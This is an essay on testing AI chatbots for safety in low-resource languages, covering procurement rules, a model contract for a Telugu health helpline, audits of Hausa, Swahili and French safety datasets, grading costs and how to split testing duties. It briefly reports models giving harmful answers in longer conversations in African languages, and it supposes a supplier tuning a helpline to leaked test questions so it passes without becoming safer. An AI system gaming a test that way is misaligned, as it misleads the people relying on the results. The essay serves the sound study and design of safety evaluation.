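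The state government buying the Telugu helpline can refuse to pay until the start-up shows it is safe. In many small languages, the government may be the only customer for a health or farming service, because the speakers are too few or too poor to attract a private buyer. A contract can also fill gaps in Indian law, where the AI guidelines are voluntary and consumer protection generally excludes free services. The contract works for open-weight models too, since the start-up has to deliver a safe helpline whichever model it uses.

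### Indian tenders ask for products that work in several languages

Three smaller purchases show the usual pattern:

- The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting wanted AI translation and voice services to spread government information "in various Indian languages". The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting's *Request for expression of interest and floating of GeM bid* (2024) set out a purchase through the Government e-Marketplace, the state's online buying site, with bids scored on quality and cost.
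- A government IT company planned a panel of up to ten start-ups to build public websites and apps. They would have to build in Bhashini, the national AI translation platform, according to SiliconIndia's *Government Invites Startups to Build Multilingual Digital Platforms Using AI Tool Bhashini*.
- The Indian Navy wanted a chatbot that would "support multiple languages". In iDEX's *FAQs for the DISC XI challenge (Samvaad.AI)* (2024), the defence innovation programme also required an approved outside firm to check the chatbot's security.

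The Navy's example shows that Indian buyers already know how to demand an independent test. They could ask for independent tests on harmful answers in Tamil as well as on hacking.

India's central government sought models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an assistant for myScheme, a website that helps people find benefits among more than 2,650 public schemes. The assistant was to give "accurate, multilingual, and context-aware responses" (National e-Governance Division, *Corrigendum/Addendum*, 2024). When a bidder asked what "multilingual" meant, the agency pointed to a clause on "efficiency in multilingual and contextual understanding", which names no languages and sets no minimum score. The models only had to meet the performance figures in the documents of the developer or its authorised partner.

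Bidders needed at least 70 marks out of 100, and the lowest price among those who passed would win:

| What the agency scored | Marks |
|---|---|
| Bidder's turnover from cloud services | 10 |
| Experience with generative AI projects | 30 |
| Demonstration: relevance to myScheme | 15 |
| Demonstration: accuracy, efficiency and scalability of any one listed model | 10 |
| Demonstration: loading data and combining models | 15 |
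| Demonstration: billing and access | 10 |
| Certified staff | 10 |

The agency gave billing and access as much weight as accuracy, and set aside no marks for language or safe answers. Because price decided the winner, a supplier that had paid for safety tests in Telugu would have been at a disadvantage. The agency could have avoided this by making the tests compulsory for every bidder.

The agency could switch to another model if it had tried to fix a problem more than three times in a year without success. That may be reasonable for slow responses, but it is far too lenient for dangerous advice.

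The tender also suggests that one public buyer may have little influence over a large developer. The agency expected to use 30 to 40 million tokens a day. Even at the top of that range and the highest listed price, $15 per million tokens, it would have paid about $219,000 a year. A developer with billions of dollars in sales is unlikely to retrain a model to keep that contract, although it might if many agencies made the same demand.

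### Maharashtra's farm-advice service

IIIT Bangalore's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Expansion and support service for MahaVISTAAR* (2025) comes closer to asking for safety in local languages. The institute wanted a supplier to expand a digital service for farmers in Maharashtra, where the main language is Marathi. The service had to accept speech and text in Indian languages and "handle code-mixed queries" (questions that mix languages). It also had to check messages, including "multilingual, code-switched input", for several kinds of threat before they reached the model.

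This is a demand for a safeguard in the users' languages, but the scope of work has no test questions, graders or pass mark for it. The institute was much more precise about reliability. It wanted the service to be available 99.9% of the time and the most serious bugs fixed within 24 hours.

The check also applies only to the farmer's message. If a farmer asks an innocent question about pesticide and the model suggests a dangerous dose, the check won't catch it.

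The institute already required the supplier to run automatic tests on new code and to block any version that failed, so it could fairly easily have added safety questions in Marathi to those tests. The questions would need to go through the whole service, because the software translates spoken questions into English and the answers back into Marathi, and a mistake in either translation could make a good answer dangerous.

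### American rules on testing and on language

The US government has detailed rules on testing the AI it buys. In its memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to test products before choosing one, as far as practicable. For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own test data, which should be inaccessible to the supplier and resemble real use as closely as possible. Contracts must let agencies repeat the evaluation regularly, for example every three or six months.

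The memo also encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one doesn't meet them. The memo doesn't mention the languages people speak, but an agency serving many Spanish speakers could reasonably argue that test data resembling real use has to include Spanish. The rules exclude common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that suggests text.

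A second memo, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does mention language. It is meant to ensure that the language models the government buys are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask for basic documents such as a model card, and may ask for more, including scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. The memo also says that "in some instances, benchmarks to compare performance across multiple languages will be necessary."

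The Office of Management and Budget doesn't specify which instances. It also tells agencies to limit these extra requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot recognises a medical emergency in Spanish would do better to rely on the April memo.

The December memo also acknowledges that a company reselling somebody else's model, like the Telugu start-up, can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has since written the memo into its mandatory purchasing rules, but the memo expires in December 2027 unless the White House extends it.

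### The EU's model clauses

European buyers can copy much of what they need from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document. They require the supplier to test the system before delivery against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The data used to develop and test the system must take account of the local setting, as in the AI Act. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year or after a substantial modification and publish the conclusions.

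Language appears only in an optional clause under which the technical documents and instructions "must be drawn up in English". A Latvian health authority could therefore adopt every clause and still receive a helpline that nobody had tested in Latvian or Russian, with a manual in English. But the European Commission leaves the required accuracy levels blank for the buyer to fill in, so the authority could set separate pass marks for Latvian and Russian.

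The clauses are weaker on updates. The supplier must repeat its formal assessment when it makes substantial changes to the system. But if the supplier is a start-up that rents its model, the model's developer may make the changes instead, and the start-up could argue that the duty doesn't apply. The buyer should extend the duty to changes made by anyone in the supply chain.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement scholar, has criticised the clauses since before the AI Act was final. He argued in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available* that they would carry the Act's shortcomings into public contracts. This applies to language, since neither the Act nor the clauses expressly require tests in each language. A lighter version of the clauses covers systems that aren't high-risk, and he expected in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that most public purchases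 of AI would fall under it.

### Singapore gives its agencies shared tools

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gives officials testing tools. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* describes a playbook on evaluating AI safety and a testing service called Litmus. Agencies can also use commercial models that GovTech has approved and fitted with its own safeguards, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. A small agency therefore doesn't have to build its own testing team.

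One of these tools is LionGuard 2, a filter for harmful text that covers "English/Singlish, Chinese, Malay, partial Tamil". GovTech built it because Western filters don't adequately handle Singapore's mixture of languages, as one of its developers explained in GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*. Private companies can also use it. But providing a filter is different from requiring a supplier to pass a test. An agency serving Tamil speakers would also have to make up for the partial coverage.

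### Refusing to buy has limits

Some writers want governments to use their purchasing power much more forcefully. In *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, Olofsson (2025) proposes that they refuse to buy AI that can't be shown to be reliable in the language the public uses. She wants this to be "a gatekeeping condition, not a checkbox". In an article for CEPA, a think tank, the former Swiss diplomat Christian Schlaepfer suggests that public buyers could require developers to invest in more languages.

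Olofsson's proposal is more useful for a helpline, because a developer can spend a lot on Telugu without making its model safe. But a buyer would still need to define "reliability" to cover safety as well as accuracy and fluency.

A strict condition could also force the government to choose between an unsafe helpline and no helpline if no bidder passes in a small language. The government could start with a narrower service that gives clinic addresses and appointment reminders, with a nurse answering medical questions.

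The agency also needs staff who can judge the evidence behind a score. Agencies could share a central team or hire a separate evaluator. For example, the Indian charity Wadhwani AI sought an evaluator for a reading tool in its 2025 tender, *Model Evaluation of AI-enabled Oral Reading Fluency solution in Hindi and Gujarati*. With either option, finding enough qualified people would still be a problem.

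Small suppliers could struggle if each had to hire its own clinicians before bidding. The myScheme tender already excluded lead bidders with an average annual turnover below ₹5 crore (about $600,000). The European Commission's clauses add to the burden, because the supplier gets no extra payment for most of the required work unless the parties agree otherwise. It would be fairer for the buyer to choose the two or three best bids, then pay for the same test on each.

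Purchasing rules also don't cover products that the government doesn't buy. A woman who asks a general chatbot about her headache gets no protection from the helpline's contract. She may still benefit if both use the same model and the state finds a fault in it that the developer then fixes.

### A clause for the Telugu helpline

A state government could put something like this in its contract:

1. The helpline must pass a safety test in Telugu before it opens. The test will cover Telugu script, Telugu in Latin letters, and Telugu mixed with English.
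2. The health department will write the questions with Telugu-speaking doctors, nurses and community health workers from several districts. There will be 300 emergencies (100 in each form of the language), 300 ordinary questions and 200 dangerous requests. The supplier will receive 40 examples but will not see the test in advance.
3. The department will put the questions to the finished helpline, with all its instructions, filters and documents in place.
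4. Two Telugu-speaking clinicians with no ties to the supplier or the developer will grade every answer separately. A third will decide when they disagree. An automated judge may sort the answers but may not decide whether one is safe.
5. To pass, the helpline may miss no more than 6 emergencies, with no more than 4 in any one form of the language. It may refuse no more than 15 ordinary questions, and may give harmful answers to no more than 5 of the 500 questions that aren't emergencies. The supplier must fix every missed emergency even if the helpline passes.
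6. The supplier must give 30 days' notice before changing the model, the instructions or the filters, and the new version must pass a fresh test before the public uses it. If the developer changes the model without warning, the supplier must tell the department within two days. It must then restore the old version or send all medical questions to a nurse until the helpline passes again.
7. The supplier must hand over the developer's safety results for Telugu, or state in writing that it has none.
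8. The department will pay for the first test and for retests after updates. The supplier will pay for a retest if the helpline fails. The department will publish the scores but not the questions.

These figures are illustrative, and the department's doctors would have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. With 300 emergencies, a helpline whose true miss rate is 1% would pass that part of the test about 96% of the time, while one that misses 5% would pass less than 1% of the time. If the department used only 50 emergencies and allowed one miss, the helpline that misses 5% would pass more than a quarter of the time.

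Without the separate limit for each form of the language, a helpline could pass the test even if it missed six of the 100 emergencies written in Latin letters.

The department also needs new questions for each retest. The Office of Management and Budget tells American agencies to keep test data away from suppliers, but a start-up running a helpline can read the test questions in its logs after the first test. It could then correct the helpline's answers to those questions without making the helpline any safer.

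The start-up can keep its promise about updates only if it controls which version of the model it uses. If it rents a hosted model, it should, before signing the contract with the state, get the developer to promise notice of updates and continued access to the old version.

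## Are there enough testers, test sets and money?

Most languages don't have enough testers, test sets and money, but the shortage differs from place to place. A large developer could easily pay for basic safety tests in all of India's main languages. A small institute could pay for one round of tests but would struggle to repeat them for every new model. In smaller languages, more money won't help quickly, because there are few native-written safety tests and few people who could write or grade new ones.

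### Safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) audits 20 datasets in three languages. It uses Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, to represent languages with little data, Swahili for those with a moderate amount and French for those with a lot. It assesses each language in a dataset separately, because the same dataset can be good in French and poor in Hausa.

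They looked at quality (who wrote the text, whether native speakers checked it and how often graders agreed) and accessibility (whether outsiders can download the data, legally use it and find out how it was made). Even good data can be inaccessible. NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset, is advertised as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but its makers never released them. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, of which 300 are available.

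The table shows what the team found for six types of harm. "Native-written" includes posts collected from social media.

| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native-written | Native-written | Native-written and translated |
| Harassment | Native-written | Native-written | Native-written and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translations only | Native-written and translated |
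| Extremism | None | Native-written, but only on incitement | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translations only | Native-written and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-generated only | Native-written | Translated only |

The most worrying result is that Hausa has no self-harm data, not even a translated test. People often talk about suicide indirectly, so a translated test may miss the phrases they use.

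The amount of data available for a language explains only some of the gaps. Access got worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. Most of the Hausa datasets are native-written, but their native-written text covers only two of the six types of harm, compared with four each in Swahili and French. But graders agreed least in Swahili, where one dataset had a kappa of 0.13, barely better than chance. Swahili has native-written data on misinformation because researchers collected it around an election, while French has none. There is less Swahili data than there seems to be, since four of the datasets draw on the same pool of tweets.

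The best evidence in the audit comes from UbuntuGuard, a 2026 test set in ten African languages, because its makers treated Hausa and Swahili identically. They started with English questions from experts, had models generate policy documents and conversations, and translated these by machine. One native speaker per language then checked 20 samples. The makers also scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score:

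| Material | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.99 | 93.31 |
| Policy documents | 93.30 | 66.37 |

They released the Hausa policy documents anyway. The Hausa conversations scored well, so the language isn't too hard to translate in general, but the same procedure doesn't guarantee the same quality in every language. A check of 20 samples is also very small. If 5% of the translations were badly wrong, the sample would include none of them more than a third of the time.

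A developer that used this test set could truthfully write in its model card that it had tested "ten African languages". Onuoha and colleagues warn against relying on such counts, because a developer may list 14 languages when its data for one of them is a few hundred machine-translated prompts that a single person checked. They want developers to state how much data they used in each language, where it came from and who checked it.

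Even a good test may not cover the risks a reader expects. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed carefully reviewed Kiswahili tasks to a later international exercise, but the tasks tested whether AI agents would assist fraud or leak private data. Someone who heard that "Kiswahili has been tested" might wrongly assume the tests covered self-harm.

The team also suggests that thin data leaves models open to attack, but this explanation is weak. It cites a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski in which newer models mostly resisted single translated requests in African languages but gave harmful answers in 42% to 71% of longer conversations. The only general safety data with longer conversations in Hausa and Swahili is machine-generated and machine-translated. However, longer conversations drew harmful answers about as often in English, which has plenty of data. The audit is also limited because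 one person rated each language in each dataset, and because the team found datasets through targeted searches and citations, so it probably missed some.

### Most tests start in English

Two broader reviews found similar problems. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, 2026) reviewed 37 test sets, 27 for safety and 10 for abilities such as reasoning. Only 8 are entirely native-written. Most of the others mix native-written, translated and machine-generated text.

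Nine of the ten ability tests focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with 7 of the 27 safety tests. Researchers therefore already know how to collect good data in these languages, but they have mostly used that knowledge to measure what models can do. Eighteen of the safety tests don't cover dialects or people mixing languages, and only five properly measure how often a system rejects harmless messages.

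These counts are approximate. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of the test sets, the two gave the same score only 51% of the time, and they agreed particularly poorly on whether data was native-written. They then tightened the definitions and revised the scores. The review also isn't fully independent of the audit, because Mustafa mentored the audit's authors.

The largest of the three surveys, from Microsoft Research India, is *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026). It covers 51 test collections containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each language in each dataset separately, 56% of the material was translated from English, 36% was native-written and 8% was partly adapted. Forty-eight languages appear in only one dataset. The paper puts this at 36% or 37% of the languages, but 48 out of 219 is 22%.

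The survey counted only about 25 combinations of a safety dataset and a language, nearly all in better-resourced languages. The true total is higher, since two of the test sets in Mustafa and Wu's review, AfriHate and RTP-LX, cover 15 and 28 languages. The survey must have left out many safety tests or classified them as something else, but its low count does show that general collections of multilingual tests rarely include safety.

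Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety results for only four: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The earlier survey by Yong and colleagues found multilingual safety training and red teaming in 5 of 24 reports. The two groups chose different models and asked slightly different questions, but their findings show no sign of much improvement.

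Public tests also become less reliable once a model has seen the questions in training. A good score then proves little, and a language with only one test is left without reliable evidence. The Microsoft team checked seven recent models and found signs of this in 67.9% of the combinations of model and language for PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. It found none for MILU, the newer set of Indian exam questions. Neither is a safety test, but published safety prompts could end up in training data in the same way, so testers have to keep paying for new questions.

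### What would it cost to test India's 22 scheduled languages?

The ten-language joint exercise used 699 English prompts, which is a reasonable size for a basic test. Suppose an institute put them to one model in each of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution:

$$699 \times 22 = 15{,}378 \text{ answers}$$

If two people grade each answer and take three minutes each, the grading takes

$$\frac{15{,}378 \times 2 \times 3}{60} \approx 1{,}540 \text{ hours}$$

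Split between 44 graders, two for each language, this is about 35 hours each, or roughly a week's work.

The total grows quickly when the institute repeats the test. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the institute might ask every question three times. It might also test four versions of each model a year.

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the prompts, once | 15 minutes per prompt, including a check by a second person | 3,840 |
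| Grading one model once | Two graders, three minutes each | 1,540 |
| Grading three runs | Every question asked three times | 4,610 |
| Grading one model for a year | Four versions, three runs each | 18,450 |
| Grading five models for a year | As above, for each model | 92,270 |

The cost depends heavily on pay. The Samiksha pilot paid 20 rupees per evaluation, or 400 rupees an hour at this speed. At that rate, grading one model once would cost about 615,000 rupees, or roughly $7,000. RTP-LX paid professional translators $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts, according to Mustafa and Wu. At those rates, the same grading would cost $29,000 to $83,000. It is hard to tell which is more typical, because only 17 of the 51 collections in the Microsoft survey disclose pay.

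Grading one model for a year would cost between about $80,000 and $1 million. A developer with billions of dollars in sales could pay that without much trouble, but an institute testing five models would find it much harder. Even at the Samiksha rate, five years of grading would cost about 185 million rupees, or 90% of what the IndiaAI Mission has set aside for all its work on safe and trusted AI.

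The institute could save money by having an automated judge grade every answer and people grade only a fifth of them. That would cut human grading from 92,270 hours to about 18,450. But automated judges tend to be less reliable in languages with little data, so people would need to grade a larger share of the answers in those languages. The institute could also run a shorter test after a minor update.

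The sum leaves out a lot:

- Native-written questions, and harmless ones to check for over-refusal.
- Doctors, lawyers and other specialists, who cost more than general graders.
- Recruitment, training, management, and a third grader for disagreements.
- Dialects, Latin-letter spellings, mixed languages, speech and longer conversations.
- Support for graders who read disturbing material.
- Computing, and repairing any faults the test finds.

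The three-minute assumption also matters. Someone can grade a one-line refusal in seconds, while a long answer about medicines might take ten minutes.

The 22 languages also do not deserve equal spending. Sanskrit is on the list but has very few native speakers, far fewer than some unlisted languages. An institute whose main aim is to protect speakers could spend Sanskrit's share on a second form of Telugu.

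### Finding people who can do the work

Evaluators in India can recruit large numbers of general graders quickly. Karya says in *Evaluating Multilingual LLMs at Scale* that it completed one of the largest human evaluations of multilingual models, for Microsoft Research, in under three weeks. CIP reports that the full Samiksha project involved more than 100,000 manual evaluations, which is over three times as many as one run of the 22-language test. But Samiksha covered only 11 languages, and graders for the other 11 would probably be harder to find.

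Specialists are much scarcer. Suppose a language has a million speakers and one in 1,000 is a doctor or nurse. An institute looking for medical graders then has about 1,000 people to approach. If only one in 500,000 can tell whether instructions for a nerve agent would work, the institute has two people to approach, and they may not want to help or may not pass a security check.

For weapons, the institute can divide the work between a vetted translator, who puts the model's answer into English, and a chemist, who judges whether it would help an attacker. The translation may lose some detail but should keep the chemistry intact. This works much less well for self-harm, because the danger often lies in the exact wording, and a psychologist reading an English translation may miss what a Hausa speaker meant. The institute would need a Hausa-speaking clinician, or a clinician and a native speaker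 who read the answers together.

Too few people were available to work on the Hausa datasets. UbuntuGuard relied on one person to check its Hausa translations. In a separate small test, one author wrote 14 harmful prompts, and no independent native speaker reviewed them. Models refused about 90% of the prompts in English and 40% in Hausa. The gap is worth following up, but a test with so few prompts and no independent review can't show how unsafe the models are in Hausa.

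Grading can also harm graders, who may spend hours reading about suicide, rape or attacks on their own community. In a small language, the same few people get asked every time. In the five-model programme, each language would need about 4,200 hours of grading a year. With a limit of two hours a day on 220 days a year, that would take ten people. Finding ten trained graders is fairly easy for Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers, but might not be possible for a language with 50,000.

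One Hausa dataset of offensive posts has no measure of how often graders agreed, because having several people label each post would have exposed more people to abuse. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason but point out that the languages with the fewest graders then also get the least checking. As a compromise, two people could grade a small sample, after software removes obvious refusals. Graders should be able to skip a topic without losing pay.

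Many people already do work similar to safety testing. Mustafa and Wu note that companies often hire content moderators in regions whose languages barely appear in safety tests. Experienced moderators could help write the test questions and grade the answers, since they know how people disguise threats or sexual content in their language.

### Access to computing and closed models

Renting a hosted model for a test costs much less than paying graders. If each of the 15,378 answers used 1,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, one run would cost about $230. Testing in languages that need more tokens per word would cost more, but probably not enough to stop a university from running the test.

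Large open-weight models cost more to run because they need specialised chips. This expense can make a tester depend on the companies it tests. Google, for example, gives free cloud computing to Indic Arena, a model ranking run by AI4Bharat, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Google also makes models that people will want to see in the ranking. In NE Herald's *Expanding AI Infrastructure in India*, AI4Bharat's Mitesh Khapra welcomes Google's help with computing power.

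The main problem with testing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, is a lack of information. Uppadhyay and colleagues gave each of the 23 releases up to five points for disclosing matters such as training languages, test languages and checks for leaked test questions. Open-weight models averaged 2.47 points and closed models 0.75. No developer of a closed model disclosed the mix of languages in its training data. Outside testers therefore have to find out by trial and error which languages a closed model was trained on, information the developer could look up.

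### Who is building more tests?

AI4Bharat is behind several of the Indian projects. In August 2026 it and Josh Talks AI, an Indian company, launched Voice of India, a platform for testing AI systems for Indian conditions. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) lists safety among the areas the platform will cover, along with speech, documents and Indian law.

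*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech test built from 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations with 36,691 speakers of 15 Indian languages. It also compares results by district, which could show a start-up where its helpline is likely to transcribe callers incorrectly. But a system can transcribe a question perfectly and still give a dangerous answer. The team keeps the test data private, which makes it harder for developers to train on, but also harder for outsiders to check.

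Voice of India, which its founders call independent, may be independent of the large foreign developers, but one founder, AI4Bharat, also helps to build models. In September AI4Bharat was a partner in four new models for Indian languages, including speech recognition and translation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT Madras' CoE Rolls Out Four AI Models for Indian Languages* (2026). Voice of India could therefore rank AI4Bharat's models against those of competitors. Anyone using the rankings should ask who pays for them and whether someone outside AI4Bharat graded its models.

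AI4Bharat's *Indic LLM-Arena* explains that the Google-supported ranking uses public ratings to compare models on safety as well as language and local context. Public ratings are useful for finding out which model writes natural Tamil, but they are a poor way to test for harm because few people will ask about suicide methods in a public trial, and those who do may prefer the model that answers.

IndicLLMSuite, which AI4Bharat was still developing in June 2026, is a more promising project for testing for local harms. Shaastra's *Marking Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of payment scams and suspicious requests involving Aadhaar, India's national identity number.

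Samiksha, the other large Indian effort, isn't a safety test. It also has more direct ties to a developer, since Microsoft researchers helped design it and write up the results. Its other partners, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, don't develop large models.

Singapore has done the most in Southeast Asia. Mustafa and Wu credit government investment, among other things, for RabakBench and SGToxicGuard, two of the three safety tests in their review that deal thoroughly with mixed languages. SGToxicGuard's researchers published poor results in Tamil for SEA-LION, which is encouraging because their own government pays for that model. But neither test covers Khmer, Lao or Burmese, and Singapore has little reason to pay for local tests in all three.

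IndoSafety covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. It adds seven types of harm specific to Indonesia, such as regional separatism, that widely used Western lists omit. Models gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and the regional languages than in formal Indonesian, so testing only in formal Indonesian would have made the models look safer than they were.

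One of those Western lists comes from MLCommons, a consortium whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. It launched AILuminate, a general safety test, in English in December 2024 and planned versions in French, Chinese and Hindi. The French version followed in February 2025. A shared test makes models easier to compare, and MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. But the test isn't fully independent, since some MLCommons members make models that it grades. The planned languages are also among the world's largest, so speakers of other languages, such as Hausa, would gain little from it.

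AfriHate, Africa's best-known effort in this area, is a dataset of about 75,000 labelled posts in 15 African languages. More than 20 institutions built it, relying on a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in under-served regions. Its data on hate speech is strong, but it doesn't cover self-harm or medical advice.

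## How could the duty be divided so that no language is left out?

The most workable division would make the developer responsible for a minimum level of safety in every language its model understands, and the deployer responsible for testing the finished product. A public body would check their results and arrange tests in languages that both have neglected. Giving the whole duty to one party would be simpler, but that party would miss either local dangers or small languages.

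### Five principles for assigning a duty

Law and economics scholars usually favour placing the duty to prevent a harm on whoever can do so most cheaply. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) imagine an accident that would do $100 of damage. The injurer can prevent it for $5, and the victim can prevent it for $50. If the law denies compensation to careless victims, the injurer may do nothing, knowing that the victim will spend the $50. The accident doesn't happen, but preventing it costs $45 more than necessary. Making 30 start-ups build filters for a fault that the developer could fix once would waste money in much the same way.

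Calabresi and Hirschoff would have a court ask who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison. They admit that the best judge of a risk isn't always the person best able to act on it. The helpline has this problem, because the start-up hears how women describe bleeding but only the developer can retrain a hosted model.

Giving the duty to the party that can carry it out at the lowest cost makes most sense when one party's precaution can replace the other's. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) gives the example of two barges about to collide, where only one has to change course. Similarly, if the developer stops its hosted model from explaining nerve agents in Lao, no deployer has to repeat the work. But even a good test of the model can't replace a test of the helpline's list of danger signs, so the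 helpline needs both tests.

A second principle is that whoever controls the cause of a problem should deal with it. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that developers create much of the gap between languages during training. Before safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful answers about as often in well-resourced languages as in low-resource ones (77.4% and 80.4%). Afterwards, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. This kind of training relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to give better ones. In low-resource languages, reward models identified the better answer only 49–50% of the time, no better than chance.

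Lucas and colleagues conclude that developers must build in safety during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Their own experiment on safety filters makes me doubt that later training is as ineffective as this implies. The filters classified messages correctly 82.8% of the time in standard American English and an average of 67.1% of the time in 50 other English dialects. Further training on dialect examples reduced the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although the filters still missed more harmful messages in six of the dialects. English dialects are an easier case than Telugu, but the result suggests that a deployer with access to the weights could repair some faults itself.

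Profit is a third possible basis. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the philosopher David Miller considers who has a special duty to put a bad situation right. According to Dzah, Miller's later work gives equal weight to six connections, including causing the harm, benefiting, being able to help and belonging to the same community. Profit is a good reason to make a developer pay for tests in Telugu, but it doesn't help the developer recognise how a Telugu speaker describes pre-eclampsia.

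The last two principles are knowledge and independence. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, wants overseers to have both but warns that the two can conflict, because overseers often learn most from friends inside the organisation. A clinician who helped build the helpline knows its weak points but may be reluctant to fail it.

| Principle | Help with a nerve agent, requested in Lao | Missed emergency on the Telugu helpline |
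|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Developer | Start-up for a missing danger sign; developer for a general weakness in Telugu |
| Control of the cause | Developer | Whoever made the faulty part |
| Profit | Mainly the developer | Developer and start-up |
| Knowledge | Weapons experts working with a translator | Telugu-speaking clinicians and health workers |
| Independence | Public body | Clinicians with no ties to either company |

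The principles conflict less if they apply to different parts of the duty. Those who profit can pay for the testing, people with local knowledge can write the questions, independent clinicians can grade the answers, and whoever controls the faulty part can fix it. Knowledge and independence will still conflict in languages with few speakers, where the only qualified graders may work for the developer or the deployer.

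### When everyone assumes that somebody else has tested

Dividing the duty could leave the helpline untested, because each party can plausibly assume that another has done the testing. The developer may expect the start-up to test its own product. The start-up may assume that a company with billions of dollars in sales has tested its model in a language with tens of millions of speakers. The state government may assume that nobody would sell it an untested helpline.

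Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. In his 2017 essay, he considers the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. If that excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. He accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A start-up that never asked for the developer's Telugu results would struggle to meet that standard.

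Companies do seem to leave gaps of this kind. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) found that companies working on language models mostly assess human rights risks when they put a model into a product, if they assess them at all. No company the researchers spoke to reported evaluating harms in many countries at once.

Suing whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply may not ensure that anyone tests. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that if neither party knows which of them could prevent the harm more cheaply, both may take too little care. Suppose a fault in Telugu would cause $100,000 of harm, and either the developer or the start-up could find and fix it for $60,000. Each thinks there is an even chance that a court would blame the other. Each would therefore lose $50,000 on average by doing nothing, which is less than the cost of finding and fixing the fault, so neither tests.

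A fine for skipping an assigned test would change this. If the fine were $70,000, the company would save money by testing, and it would owe the fine for skipping the test even if the other company had tested or nobody got hurt. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they describe an ideal regulator, one the industry hasn't captured. India doesn't yet have a regulator with the power to impose such a fine.

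Thompson's remedy is to appoint specific overseers with precise duties, which he admits means involving more people. For AI models, the overseer could keep a public register of who last tested each model in each language, when, and for what. If the register showed no test for emergencies in Telugu, the state's health department would know that it couldn't rely on somebody else's test.

### Comparing the main schemes

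Few people want one party to do everything, but several proposals would give one party most of the responsibility. This table shows what each approach would probably mean for the Telugu helpline.

| Scheme | Closest proposal | Likely result for the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Lucas and colleagues, for the technical repairs | The model improves, but nobody tests the start-up's danger signs or documents |
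| Deployer alone | Meta's terms for unlisted languages; Chetan Mangalwedhe's binding rules for sensitive uses | The start-up finds missed emergencies but can't retrain a hosted model |
| Public testing | Srinivas Padmanabhuni's regulator with power to demand tests | A good independent test, if the regulator has time for this product |
| Layered split | Frontier Model Forum's shared duty and "safety floor", combined with IMDA's advice to deployers | Somebody tests every part, if the duties are precise |

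In 2025, Peppin and colleagues at Cohere recommended measures that would make any of these schemes easier. They want governments to support open test sets, both translated and local, pay for long-term annotation work in endangered languages, and give researchers more computing power. They also want governments to encourage developers to report how well their models perform in each language. These measures are sensible, but they don't oblige anyone to test a particular language, so a developer could follow all the advice and still leave Telugu out.

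Lucas and colleagues divide the work further. They want companies to publish safety results for each language and invite outside auditors, and they want regulators to make this reporting mandatory. Civil-society groups would record failures in local languages and learn to run audits. But the paper gives "industry" a single list of tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the developer or the start-up should test the helpline.

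They also propose "universal floors", standards that apply everywhere, for harms such as weapons instructions and child sexual abuse material. The affected communities would decide what else counts as harmful. This fits a layered split well, since the developer could enforce the universal standards and local people could define the rest.

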